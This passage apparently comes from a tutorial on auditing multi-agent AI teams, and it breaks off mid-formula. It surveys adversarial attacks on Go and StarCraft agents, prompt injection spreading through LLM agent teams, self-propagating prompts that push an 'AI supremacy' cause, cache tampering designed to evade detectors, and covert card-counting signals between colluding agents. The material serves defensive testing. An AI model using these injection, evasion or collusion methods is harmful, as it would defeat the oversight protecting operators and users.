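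Nakamura and colleagues also assume that the auditor knows which agents might be colluding. A team of ten has 45 possible pairs and 1,013 possible groups of two or more. An auditor who tests every pair and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each should expect about two false alarms, even if no agents are colluding. It is better to pick out a few suspicious pairs in one set of runs and test them again in another.

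For the invoice company, the simplest baseline is probably to have a person compare a random sample of approved drafts with the invoices and orders. This gives an error rate without assuming that any earlier version of the team was honest. The person still needs a rule for borderline cases such as part deliveries.

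## Searching for attacks on teams trained by reinforcement learning

In the tests on the invoice team so far, the auditor chose each change by hand. In an adversarial test, the auditor decides what an attacker may interfere with, and a program searches for the interference that does the most harm. The theory is clearest for agents trained by reinforcement learning, because they have a numerical score that an attacker can try to lower.

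### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker controls, what the attacker knows and how many attempts the attacker gets. For the invoice team, the attacker might control any of these:

| Under the attacker's control | Example |
|---|---|
| An agent's observations | Altering the figures that the checker reads |
| Messages between agents | Adding or deleting supplier notes |
| One whole agent | Replacing the drafter with one that works against the company |
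| The environment | Choosing when invoices arrive and for how much |

A white-box attacker has the agents' weights, while a black-box attacker sees only what the agents do. A grey-box attacker can feed inputs to the network and read its outputs, but cannot see the weights. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most published attacks need white-box access or rules specific to one environment. An auditor may reasonably use more access than a real attacker would have, because the extra access makes weaknesses easier to find.

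The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the situation. A supplier whom the company would drop after two strange invoices gets two, but one with a copy of the software can practise indefinitely.

### Average and worst-case scores

Write J(π, ν) for the team's expected score when its agents follow the policies π and the attacker uses attack ν. If V is the set of attacks that the threat model permits, the team's *robustness* is its worst expected score:

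> min J(π, ν) over all ν in V

An average score is a poor guide to this minimum because it weights each situation by how often it occurs. Suppose the invoice team pays 99.9% of invoices correctly but always overpays when a certain amount coincides with a certain date, which happens once in 100,000 invoices. Correcting the fault would raise the average by only a thousandth of a percentage point, but a supplier who knew about it could exploit it every time.

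Testing against a fixed set of opponents has the same weakness. A rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock beats every opponent who always chooses scissors, but loses every game to one who chooses paper. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore calculates *exploitability*, which is how much each player could gain by switching to the best possible reply while the others keep their strategies, averaged over the players.

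Researchers can calculate this exactly in small games. They can also check every move in a game such as Connect Four against a perfect solver. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) does this, and points out that a program can win at a superhuman rate and still miss the best moves. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and most agent teams have no solver, so a tester has to search for attacks instead.

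### How the search works

The tester first freezes the team's weights. From the attacker's point of view, the team is then just part of the environment, however many agents it contains. If T gives the probabilities of the next state, the attacker faces

> T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(b | s)

where s is the current state, a is the attacker's action and b is the team's. This is an ordinary problem for a single learner, and the tester can train an attacker with standard reinforcement learning by rewarding it when the team does badly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes this kind of test on Solly, an AI that plays liar's poker. A small network was enough for the attacker, because its opponent no longer changed.

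For the invoice team, the attacker could be a simulated supplier that chooses the amounts and timing of invoices and is rewarded for every pound the company overpays. After thousands of simulated months, it might learn to send 300 small, genuine invoices in one afternoon, followed by an inflated one. This would work because a long queue leads the drafter to write "terms as before". Neither the supplier nor the auditor would need information about this link to find the attack.

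Next, the auditor stops training the attacker and repeats the attack from new random starting points, to check that it did not succeed by chance. Finally, the auditor looks for the trigger. They could spread the 300 invoices over a month, or keep the timing and vary the amounts. If only spreading them out stops the overpayment, the trigger is probably the length of the queue.

### Adversarial policies

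*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used this method against simulated robots that had learned to compete by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of games, while an attacker trained to take its place won 86%. The attacker lay on the ground in contorted positions throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched.

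The attacker trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the runner. It had black-box access, with no limit on how often it could observe the runner's actions.

To find out why the attack worked, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the runner. The blinded runner lost more often to the normal blocker but beat the attacker in 99% of games, so the attack depended on what the runner saw. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to defeat the runner, because opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

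Results were weaker elsewhere. In sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the game, the attacker learned to kneel. It did well against one wrestler but worse than normal opponents did against two others.

The researchers then retrained the runner against the attacker, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But when they repeated the search against the retrained runner, they found a new attacker that won at least as often as the first, this time by tripping the runner.

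### The attacks on KataGo

The robots were not especially good at their games, so better players might have been harder to fool. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go is a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it normally considers many possible continuations before each move.

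Their first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The same attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

A second search, against a patched version of KataGo, found a different weakness. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Even at ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

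The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. Its success comes from one blind spot, and human experts can exploit the same one. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). By contrast, a Go expert among Wang and colleagues, who had learned the ring attack from the attacker's games, beat a KataGo bot after giving *it* a nine-stone head start. (The two matches were against different versions of KataGo.)

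KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Wang and colleagues compared its internal activations in two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a gap. The clearest differences were in a few channels of one layer, which suggests the misjudgement arises there.

The attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without any training against them. These rates are low, but a player of its ability should win almost no games against either program. An outsider who cannot query a company's agents might therefore develop an attack on a similar public system first.

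### Attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. Against a later version, the original attacker won none of 50 games. After further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each time training new attackers against the defended program. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which by then included many more examples. The second alternated between training an attacker and training a defender, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. All three remained vulnerable to ring attacks, even with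 65,536 search steps per move:

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The defences helped. Attacks generally needed more computing power to succeed, and the defended programs did well against attacks they had trained on. However, they seemed to learn particular versions of the ring attack rather than the general principle, which human players grasp easily. The transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause may be training by self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that play as it does.

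*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a later design that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games recorded by Wang and colleagues, it cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. This is encouraging, but the attacker in a recorded game cannot adapt to a new defence. The defences that Tseng and colleagues broke had also done well against old attacks.

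### Successful and failed searches

A successful attack proves that the team has a weakness. If the attack reduces the team's expected score to 3, its worst-case score is at most 3, whatever else the auditor has missed. A failed search does not establish a lower bound on the worst-case score, because a different search might have found an attack.

A failed attack can make a defender look safer than it is. Tseng and colleagues trained one attacker against the defender from the ninth round of training. It won 81% of games when the defender used 512 search steps per move, but only 4% at 4,096, and then stopped improving. From this attacker alone, they might have concluded that more search made the defender nearly safe. But another attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 steps. Three defenders from earlier rounds had also seemed unusually tough until this second attacker beat them too. Tseng and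 colleagues think the attackers originally trained against those three had simply got stuck.

*Position* (2025), a paper about the security of machine-learning models, describes a similar cycle in other areas. Developers defend against known attacks, and attackers look for an undefended route.

An auditor who finds no attack should report how hard they looked, including the threat model, the computing power used and the number of separate starting points. It also helps to plant a weakness in a copy of the team and run the same search on it. If the search misses the planted weakness, its failure to find others is little evidence that none exist.

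Tseng and colleagues also measure robustness by how much computing power it takes to train a successful attacker. This is more practical than looking for the worst case, but it has the same limitation, because there may be a successful attacker that takes less computing power to train than any found so far.

### Corrupting one member of a team

The method for attacking single players and the warning about average scores also apply to teams, but the results are harder to interpret. A perfect Go player has no weakness to exploit, so a loss to a weak opponent reveals a mistake. But even a perfect team may fail if one of its members works against it, so an auditor has to compare the attack with something milder, such as a member that acts at random.

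Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, provide such a comparison. They attacked a team of five agents that fight an equal number of computer-controlled units in the video game StarCraft II. They first took control of one agent, left the other four unchanged, and tried several ways of choosing its actions:

| Behaviour of the fifth agent | Average team reward | Games won |
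|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.0 | 99.8% |
| Random actions | 11.1 | 3.4% |
| Trained to minimise the team's reward | 9.4 | 0% |

The trained saboteur caused the fall to 0%, but random actions had nearly the same effect. Most of the damage came from losing a useful member in an even fight. The saboteur mainly hid until its team was almost defeated, then walked towards the enemy, although it sometimes lured teammates along.

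The paper's second experiment is more worrying because the attacker did almost as much damage by changing only what the fifth agent observed. At each step, the saboteur's policy chose a harmful action. A program then used the fifth agent's weights to choose which of that agent's 96 inputs to alter, changing two at a time until the agent preferred the harmful action. This reduced the reward by 10.62 points, compared with 10.65 when the attacker controlled the agent directly. An auditor should therefore ask who can alter an agent's inputs as well as who can control the agent.

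Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a team needs to withstand attacks on its observations, rewards and actions, since an attacker can choose among them. They tested two common training methods, QMIX and MAPPO, on StarCraft teams of five and eleven. The figures are the percentage of games won, out of 32 games each:

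| Team | No attack | Observations | Rewards | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, 5 agents | 97 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| MAPPO, 5 agents | 100 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| QMIX, 11 agents | 100 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| MAPPO, 11 agents | 100 | 31 | 0 | 0 |

When the attacker shifted the agents' inputs by 0.05 in the observation test, MAPPO did much better than QMIX, even though both methods use the same kind of network for each agent. Guo and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from training, so an auditor could not detect it from the agents' design.

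The action test replaced one agent with a trained traitor. One traitor among eleven was enough to lose nearly every game.

Unlike the other tests, the reward test interferes with training. Guo and colleagues reversed the sign of the largest 10% of rewards in each training game, which punished agents for damaging the enemy, and the agents learned to run away. An auditor cannot run this test on a finished team, but can ask who could alter the rewards during training.

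Attacks have continued to improve, so a team that passed an older test may fail a newer one. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) altered the observations of one agent in a five-agent QMIX team and reduced the team's reward more than earlier methods did, including one designed for cooperative teams. *SAJA* (2025) combines attacks on observations with attacks on actions.

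### Finding failures without an attacker

Teams can also fail when nobody interferes with them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a program that searches for settings in which trained agents do badly. MADRID is faster than the method used against KataGo because it does not have to train an opponent.

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) looks for disagreement within the team. Many agents choose actions by estimating the total reward that would follow from each. Agents that share a reward should make similar estimates in the same situation. If one estimates 100 points and another estimates 20, at least one is wrong, and they may be about to act on incompatible plans.

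DisQ checks the agents' estimates at the start of a possible test and runs the test only if the gap is large. This saves time because the check does not require running the simulation. In most of the set-ups tested, across four simulated environments, DisQ found more failures than random testing or a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most promising tests.

DisQ needs access to the agents' estimates, which some training methods do not produce separately for each agent. It also misses disagreements that arise later in a run. Agents can also agree and still do the wrong thing. For example, the invoice team's drafter and checker might both correctly estimate that skipping the check will earn a high score.

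### Certified bounds

A certificate is a proof that no attack up to a certain size can change an agent's action, including attacks that nobody has thought of. The usual method is randomised smoothing. Before each action, the agent's software makes many copies of its observation, adds random noise to each, and records which action the agent would choose for each copy. The agent then takes the most common choice. If one action is chosen far more often than the others, a small change to the observation cannot change the result.

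The noise in each input follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p be a lower bound on the probability of the most common action and q an upper bound on that of the runner-up. The action is then certain to stay the same for any change to the observation no larger than

> d = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input. Suppose σ is 0.1, p is 0.9 and q is 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, d is 0.05 × 2.56, or about 0.13.

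This is a small disturbance. If an agent has 96 inputs, as in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, an attacker who changed them all equally could move each by only 0.013 before leaving the certified range. Shifting every input by 0.05, as Guo and colleagues did in their observation test, would be a change of 0.49. The attack by Lin and colleagues was larger, averaging at least 0.85.

More noise can extend the range but makes it harder for the agent to act well. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extended the method from single decisions to the total reward an agent earns over a run. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) improved the trade-off by training agents with certification in mind, which raised the guaranteed reward to as much as twice that of earlier methods. Both papers deal with single agents.

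In *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) extended certificates to teams and tested them on two and four agents. They calculated d for each agent and used the smallest value, that of the least robust agent, as the bound for the team. They also searched for a lower bound on the team's total reward when every observation may change by that much.

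Any certificate can be wrong, because p and q are estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, and the risk of error grows in a team because it needs more certificates. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, four agents acting for 50 steps need 200 certificates, and the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. Mu and colleagues therefore limit the expected share of wrong certificates instead of the chance of any error, and account for how much each agent matters to the team's reward. The bound for each step covers only the agents that pass the statistical test, so an auditor should check which agents a certificate covers as well as how large its bound is.

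A certificate also applies only to the smoothed agents. If the company runs the original agents to save time, the guarantee no longer holds. The certificate also does not show that the certified action is a good one, since a checker that approves everything would never change its action.

Finally, the attacker has to keep its changes within the permitted size. The robot that lay on the ground greatly changed what the runner saw, using only moves that the game allowed. A corrupted drafter could likewise rewrite an entire supplier note. With text, even the idea of a small change is doubtful, because adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction.

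## Testing teams of language-model agents against manipulation

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of tokens. Training teaches it to treat some of that stream as instructions and the rest as data, but nothing in the software enforces the distinction. A supplier may therefore only need to write instructions in an invoice's remarks box to attack the agent that processes it, whereas attacking one of the StarCraft agents required a program to calculate which of 96 numbers to alter.

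*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) defines *indirect prompt injection* as hiding malicious instructions in material that an agent processes, such as web pages, emails or tool outputs. In cross-agent injection, a compromised agent puts malicious instructions into messages that other agents read.

In a team, an agent with no dangerous permissions may read a planted sentence and pass it on, perhaps reworded, to an agent that has them. A test therefore has to follow the text to the final action. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025), planted content enters through an agent at the edge of the team, and an attack counts as successful only if the content passes through several agents and produces the intended effect at the end.

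### Outside documents

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) compares an agent working alone with the same model in a team. When GPT-4o ran code by itself, planted text got it to leak private files in about one run in 50. In a team, it leaked them in 72% of runs with one version of the attack and 80% with another. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may resist better, but a gap this large is a good reason to test the whole team.

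Checking what enters the team from outside may not be enough either. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes a compliance agent that incorporates an instruction from a tool's output into its reasoning. The team's perimeter defences never inspect that output, and the instruction compromises every later stage.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) introduces MultiAgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary tasks with malicious ones planted in tool outputs. It adapts an earlier single-agent benchmark by dividing the tools among several agents. The researchers first checked that this division did not make the ordinary tasks much harder, which matters because a team can look secure if it is too incompetent to carry out the attacker's request. They applied CaMeL, a defence that prevents untrusted data from determining which actions an agent takes, either to each agent separately or to the whole team.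 Teams protected as a whole generally completed only slightly fewer tasks than those whose agents were protected separately. One model, Fable 5, often refused on safety grounds. An auditor should count refusals separately, since they do not show that a team can tell planted text from genuine text.

Planted text need not look like an instruction. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) split an attack between a key phrase in the user's request and a hidden template in an agent from an outside supplier. They ran each configuration 50 times and compared four conditions: neither half, the phrase alone, the template alone, and both. The attack activated mainly when both halves met in the same agent. Neither restrictions on tools nor filters for malicious text reliably stopped it, because each half looked harmless on its own.

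Arif and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the compromised agent printed a preset marker, so they measured activation, not damage. Their simulated router also allowed the attack to make the phrase more likely to reach the right agent, which a real attacker might not be able to do. But the four conditions suit the invoice team well, because "terms as before" is harmless until it reaches a checker that has learned to respond to it.

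### Messages between agents

An attacker may be able to alter messages in transit, especially if the agents run on different servers. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests such attacks on teams of GPT-4o agents. The attacker could change only what one agent received, and did not know how the team was organised. A separate language model wrote the false messages and adapted them as the conversation went on.

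In one test, the attacker tried to make the team answer multiple-choice biology questions with the letter four places after the correct one. This worked in 93.1% of cases when the agents formed a chain, 43.9% when they could all talk to one another, and 40.7% when they formed a tree. The other agents could object to such an odd answer, but they objected much less to an extra function, presented as a safety check, that scanned the user's files. On one set of programming problems, the attacker got that function into the final code in at least 82% of cases with every layout. An auditor who tests only obvious tampering will therefore overestimate how much discussion protects a team.

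The victim's position mattered as much as the layout. In the all-to-all team, the attacker's success rate on the biology questions rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when it targeted the third speaker instead of the second. The attacker's skill mattered too, and the least persuasive of three versions succeeded against the tree layout only 19.5% of the time. Auditors therefore learn little about a team from one weak attack on one agent.

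He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems for writing software. MetaGPT, a chain with no monitoring, failed in at least 75% of cases whichever agent they targeted. ChatDev sets a goal and a required output for each phase of the work. Attacks through its two executive agents never succeeded, while attacks through the agents that wrote the code succeeded in 45% to 69% of cases.

### One faulty member

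Authenticating messages would stop tampering in transit but would not help if the sender is faulty. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) corrupted one agent at a time in six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's profile so that it would make subtle mistakes, or used a program to insert errors into its messages.

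Performance fell by 22.6% on programming but by only 4.7% on translation. Errors that looked like correct code did more harm than broken syntax, and a comment that someone had fixed a bug could lead all six systems to accept faulty code. Obvious errors sometimes helped. In one case, an agent noticed an inserted error and asked for a correction, and the rewrite also fixed an older, unnoticed mistake. A tester should therefore plant plausible errors, because blatant ones may make the team look more robust than it is.

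Huang and colleagues tried two defences. They told every agent to challenge the work it received, and they added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. One programming team solved 76.2% of problems normally and 43.3% with a faulty member. With both defences it solved 75.0%, which recovers 96% of the loss. However, they tested the defences only against their own two ways of creating errors. Neither adapted to the inspector, so the result is weak evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who knows what the inspector looks for.

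### Instructions that spread through memory

Some planted text includes a request to pass it on. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, used an automated search to write prompts that promote a cause and urge other agents to spread it. They gave such a prompt to one of six agents in a simulated programming project and allowed that agent only to send messages. They counted an agent as infected only if its memory file advocated the cause at the end.

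A harmless cause, the welfare of whales, spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A harmful one, the supremacy of AI over humans, spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some agents that took up a cause stopped programming and worked for it instead.

A second experiment tested whether instructions could outlast a conversation. Agents met in pairs to exchange messages, then lost all memory of the meeting except what they had saved in files. This time the planted text also asked for an action, such as creating an advertisement or deleting a user's files. The software automatically loaded one file into each agent's prompt. Agents with the text in that file infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. When the text was in another file, the rate was 17%,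 mostly because the agent never mentioned the text. At 55%, an agent that meets two others infects 1.1 of them on average, so the number of infected agents can grow.

The auditor should also restart the agents with their saved files and check whether the planted text still affects them. A test that ends with the conversation would miss any effect that persists through those files.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' standing instructions stopped the spread completely in the second experiment. The warning still worked when Papadopoulos and colleagues reran their search to look for text that would defeat it. This is better evidence than most defences have, though a more skilled attacker might do better than their search. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and Anthropic's models were among those tested. The warning is unlikely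 to help the invoice team, because "terms as before" contains no instruction to spread it.

### How the layout changes the damage

Studies of team layout seem to disagree:

| Study | What went wrong | Least damage | Most damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, biology questions | Someone altered one agent's incoming messages | Tree: attack succeeded in 40.7% of cases | Chain: 93.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | One member made errors | Hierarchy: performance fell by 5.5% | Chain: 23.7% |
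| Zhou and colleagues | Messages were lost or damaged by accident | Flat team: 53.0% of tasks succeeded | Hierarchy: 3.2%; chain: 3.3% |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | One member spread a cause | Member could reach one colleague | Member could reach everyone |

Chains do badly in the first three, but hierarchies do best in one and worst in another. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a likely explanation. The researchers introduced communication faults into teams working on 100 tasks, in more than 29,000 runs. Nearly all of the flat team's advantage came at the stage where agents hand their evidence to whoever checks it or makes the decision. When a message was lost at that stage, the flat team's success rate was about 67 percentage points higher than the others', because the evidence could arrive by a second path. For faults at the two earlier stages they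 tested, the layouts differed by less than 0.7 points.

The hierarchies that Huang and colleagues tested also had a second path, since the agent at the top saw several answers to the same question. Protection against errors therefore probably comes from a decision-maker with independent evidence, whatever the team's shape. The tree in the study by He and colleagues had another advantage over the chain. It had six agents rather than three, so the attacker controlled a smaller share of the messages.

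Harmful text can also reach more agents when there are more connections, which explains the last row of the table. A second path helps only while it remains unaffected. Zhou and colleagues found that recovery failed when the same fault affected every path, and an attacker who knew about the second path would try to cause this.

The invoice team's checker receives the drafter's work but can also read the invoice and the order, which gives it a second path to the information. Under the convention, the checker stops reading those two documents, so the second path no longer protects the team. An auditor should therefore check which paths the agents use as well as which ones exist.

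### Malicious specialists that share caches

In all these attacks, somebody could in principle read the harmful text. Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, studied teams whose members pass on key-value caches, the stored numbers that let one model continue from what another has read. They split the evidence for each of 65 questions among about four specialists, so that none had all of it. Each specialist sent a coordinator a short written statement and its whole cache. A verifier could read the statements but not the caches.

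With honest specialists, the model Qwen3-4B answered 22 questions (33.8%) exactly right when the specialists sent caches and 15 (23.1%) when they sent only text. This difference could be due to chance. A test on 7,405 questions from another benchmark gave stronger evidence, with 45.0% answered exactly right using caches and 24.4% using only text. The caches averaged 279 megabytes per question in the smaller test.

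Brito and Baquero then made one specialist per question malicious. In these runs, the honest team scored 32.3%. When the malicious specialist argued for a wrong answer, the score fell to 23.1%, again within the range of chance, though the coordinator chose the attacker's answer on 27 of the 65 questions. When the attacker replaced part of the specialist's cache with random numbers, or multiplied that part by eight, the team got nothing right. The specialist's written statement could still be plausible. Reversing the sign of the same numbers did no measurable harm, so not every disturbance made the coordinator fail. Under similar attacks, the text-only team got 28% to 32% right, no worse than its honest score.

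Reading the statements was a poor defence because the verifier rejected honest specialists almost as often as malicious ones. When the malicious specialists argued for wrong answers, it rejected 33 of the 65 (51%), but also 89 of the 188 honest specialists (47%).

A second defence rejected any specialist whose cache contained unusually large numbers compared with the others. It caught all 65 random replacements and all 65 multiplied caches, rejected no honest specialist, and restored the score to at least 33.8%. Brito and Baquero then designed an attack to evade it. They used the coordinator's weights and the correct answer to find changes that made that answer less likely but kept the numbers at a normal size. The defence caught none of the 65 altered caches, and the score fell to 7.7%.

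A trained detector also caught none when the attacker took it into account, and the team scored 9.2%, less than the 10.8% it got by discarding a specialist at random. However, the attacker needed a great deal of access. Changes calculated for one question did much less harm when reused on another, and the team still scored 24.6%.

### What integrity checks can detect

Brito and Baquero had more success with a message authentication code. The sender's software uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the cache, the sender's identity and details of the session. The coordinator's software repeats the calculation, and any change to the cache produces a different code. In a test that replayed stored records rather than complete caches, the check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. Separate tests on real caches detected a change to a single number.

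This proves that nobody altered the cache after the sender signed it, but a malicious specialist can still sign a malicious cache.

In *KVMARK*, Beheshti and Xu (2026) try to narrow this gap by hiding a mark in the cache. KVMARK uses a secret key to choose 16 of the 128 dimensions in each part of the cache, then adds a small amount to some of the numbers there and subtracts it from others. Someone with the key can score how strongly this pattern is present, and a cache passes if it scores above 0.01.

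KVMARK was tested on four agents that solved school mathematics problems in sequence, with 1,500 handoffs. Honest caches scored at least 0.291, and checks with the wrong key never scored above 0.007, so KVMARK can recognise a cache made without the key. When the key also depended on the question, only one in 500 caches copied from an earlier question passed. KVMARK can also expose an agent that ignores its input and invents a replacement, because the earlier agents' marks disappear.

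Beheshti and Xu also report 100% detection under every tampering attack they tried, but this means that the software still found the mark. By the rule for passing, the tampered caches would have been accepted:

| Change to the cache | Average score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Harmless compression to 8-bit numbers | 0.296 | 93.0% |
| Moderate noise in the stored values | 0.291 | 0.0% |
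| Targeted change to keys and values | 0.302 | 1.4% |
| Strong noise in keys and values | 0.036 | 1.0% |

A stricter threshold might catch some of these, but the targeted change ruined the answers while lowering the score less than harmless compression did. Beheshti and Xu could identify the layers an attacker had altered, but only by comparing the caches with untouched copies, which a company would not normally have. They also tested attackers who knew the method but not the key, but those attackers tried to remove or overwrite the mark, whereas someone tampering with a cache would want to keep it.

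KVMARK also does not detect an agent that reads its input, adds a valid mark and passes on a biased result, as Beheshti and Xu acknowledge. The invoice team's drafter would pass both checks because it is the genuine drafter and nobody alters its notes.

### A test plan for the invoice team

Suppose earlier tests have made the auditor suspect the phrase "terms as before". The auditor next needs to find out what happens if an honest supplier sends an invoice that is too high and happens to type those words in the remarks box, which the drafter copies into the notes.

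The auditor works on a copy of the system with frozen weights and a dummy bank, and prepares 300 invoices that each charge 10% more than the order. Each run includes one of these invoices and nine correct ones, and starts with a fresh copy of the notes file so that nothing carries over from earlier runs. The queue must be short, because when it is long the drafter writes the phrase itself and the checker already approves most wrong drafts, so the supplier's words could make little difference.

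Every wrong invoice goes through the team three times:

- **Baseline:** the remarks box is empty.
- **Control:** the box contains an unrelated remark of similar length, such as "ring before noon".
- **Interference:** the box contains "terms as before".

The main measure is the share of wrong invoices that the team pays. The auditor also records whether the checker opened the order and how many correct invoices the team pays, because a team that rejects everything is safe but useless. If the phrase raises the share of wrong payments from 2% to 8%, 300 runs per version give roughly a 90% chance of a statistically significant result, while 20 runs would probably miss the increase.

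The auditor then tests each agent alone on the same cases, 300 times per version. The checker gets the invoice, the order and the draft, but an empty notes file. The drafter gets the invoice, and the auditor records whether it copies the remark. The releaser gets drafts that nobody has approved. In a final test, the auditor puts the remark into the checker's notes by hand, in the drafter's usual format. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

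| Test | Empty box | Unrelated remark | "Terms as before" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole team: wrong invoices paid | 2% | 2% | 45% |
| Drafter alone: remark copied into notes | – | 90% | 90% |
| Checker alone: wrong drafts approved | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Releaser alone: unapproved drafts paid | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Checker with the remark in its notes: wrong drafts approved | – | 2% | 50% |

No agent fails on its own. The drafter copies remarks as the company intended, and the checker catches nearly every error, even when the phrase is on the invoice it is given. The problem appears in the last row, where the checker finds the phrase in the notes and approves half of the wrong drafts. Since the drafter copies the phrase 90% of the time, this accounts for the team's 45%.

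An auditor with no particular phrase in mind can take the 50 most common phrases in the notes file, try each in 20 runs, and repeat the full test on the worst few with new invoices. Twenty runs would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the table, but might miss a small one.

The company might respond by stopping the drafter from copying remarks. Repeating the 300 runs would show whether this works against the original invoices. The auditor should then explain the change to a second tester and allow, say, 1,000 attempts to get the phrase into the notes by another route, such as an item description or the supplier's name.

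## Reading coordination from the agents' internal states

The tests on the invoice team worked because the signal was a phrase that an auditor could add, delete or reword. Agents can also signal without any telltale phrase. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) built a blackjack game in which two of the four players secretly work together. One counts the cards and signals whether the odds are good, and the other bets accordingly. The pair invent a new code in private before each game. In one game, the counter asked a question when the count was bad, made a plain statement when it was neutral and made an enthusiastic remark when it was good, all of which sounded like ordinary chat to the other players.

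The model behind that player must still use its activations to compute what to signal. Interpretability, the study of what these internal numbers represent, might therefore reveal coordination that isn't visible in the messages. It requires access to every agent's activations, which a company has if it runs the models itself but usually lacks if it rents them.

### How a probe works

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect some property. Rose and colleagues trained theirs on committee discussions in which two of four agents had secret instructions to push for a particular option. They recorded each agent's hidden state at the last token of its public messages, in five layers near the middle of the model. In Qwen3-32B, each hidden state is a list of 5,120 numbers.

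They labelled each list "colluder" or "honest" and rescaled the numbers so that each had an average of zero and the same spread. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then found the weights that best separated the two labels. The score of a new agent is

> s = z · d

where z is its rescaled hidden state and d is the list of weights, scaled to length one. The dot means that each number in z is multiplied by the matching weight and the results are added up. If there were only two numbers, with weights of 0.8 and −0.6, an agent with the state (1.5, −0.5) would score 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5. An agent with the state (0.2, 0.5) would score 0.16 − 0.3 = −0.14, so the first looks more like a colluder.

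### Combining the scores of several agents

The auditor now has one score per agent, but does not know which agents might be colluding, or how many. The usual starting point is the likelihood ratio:

> Λ = p₁(x) / p₀(x)

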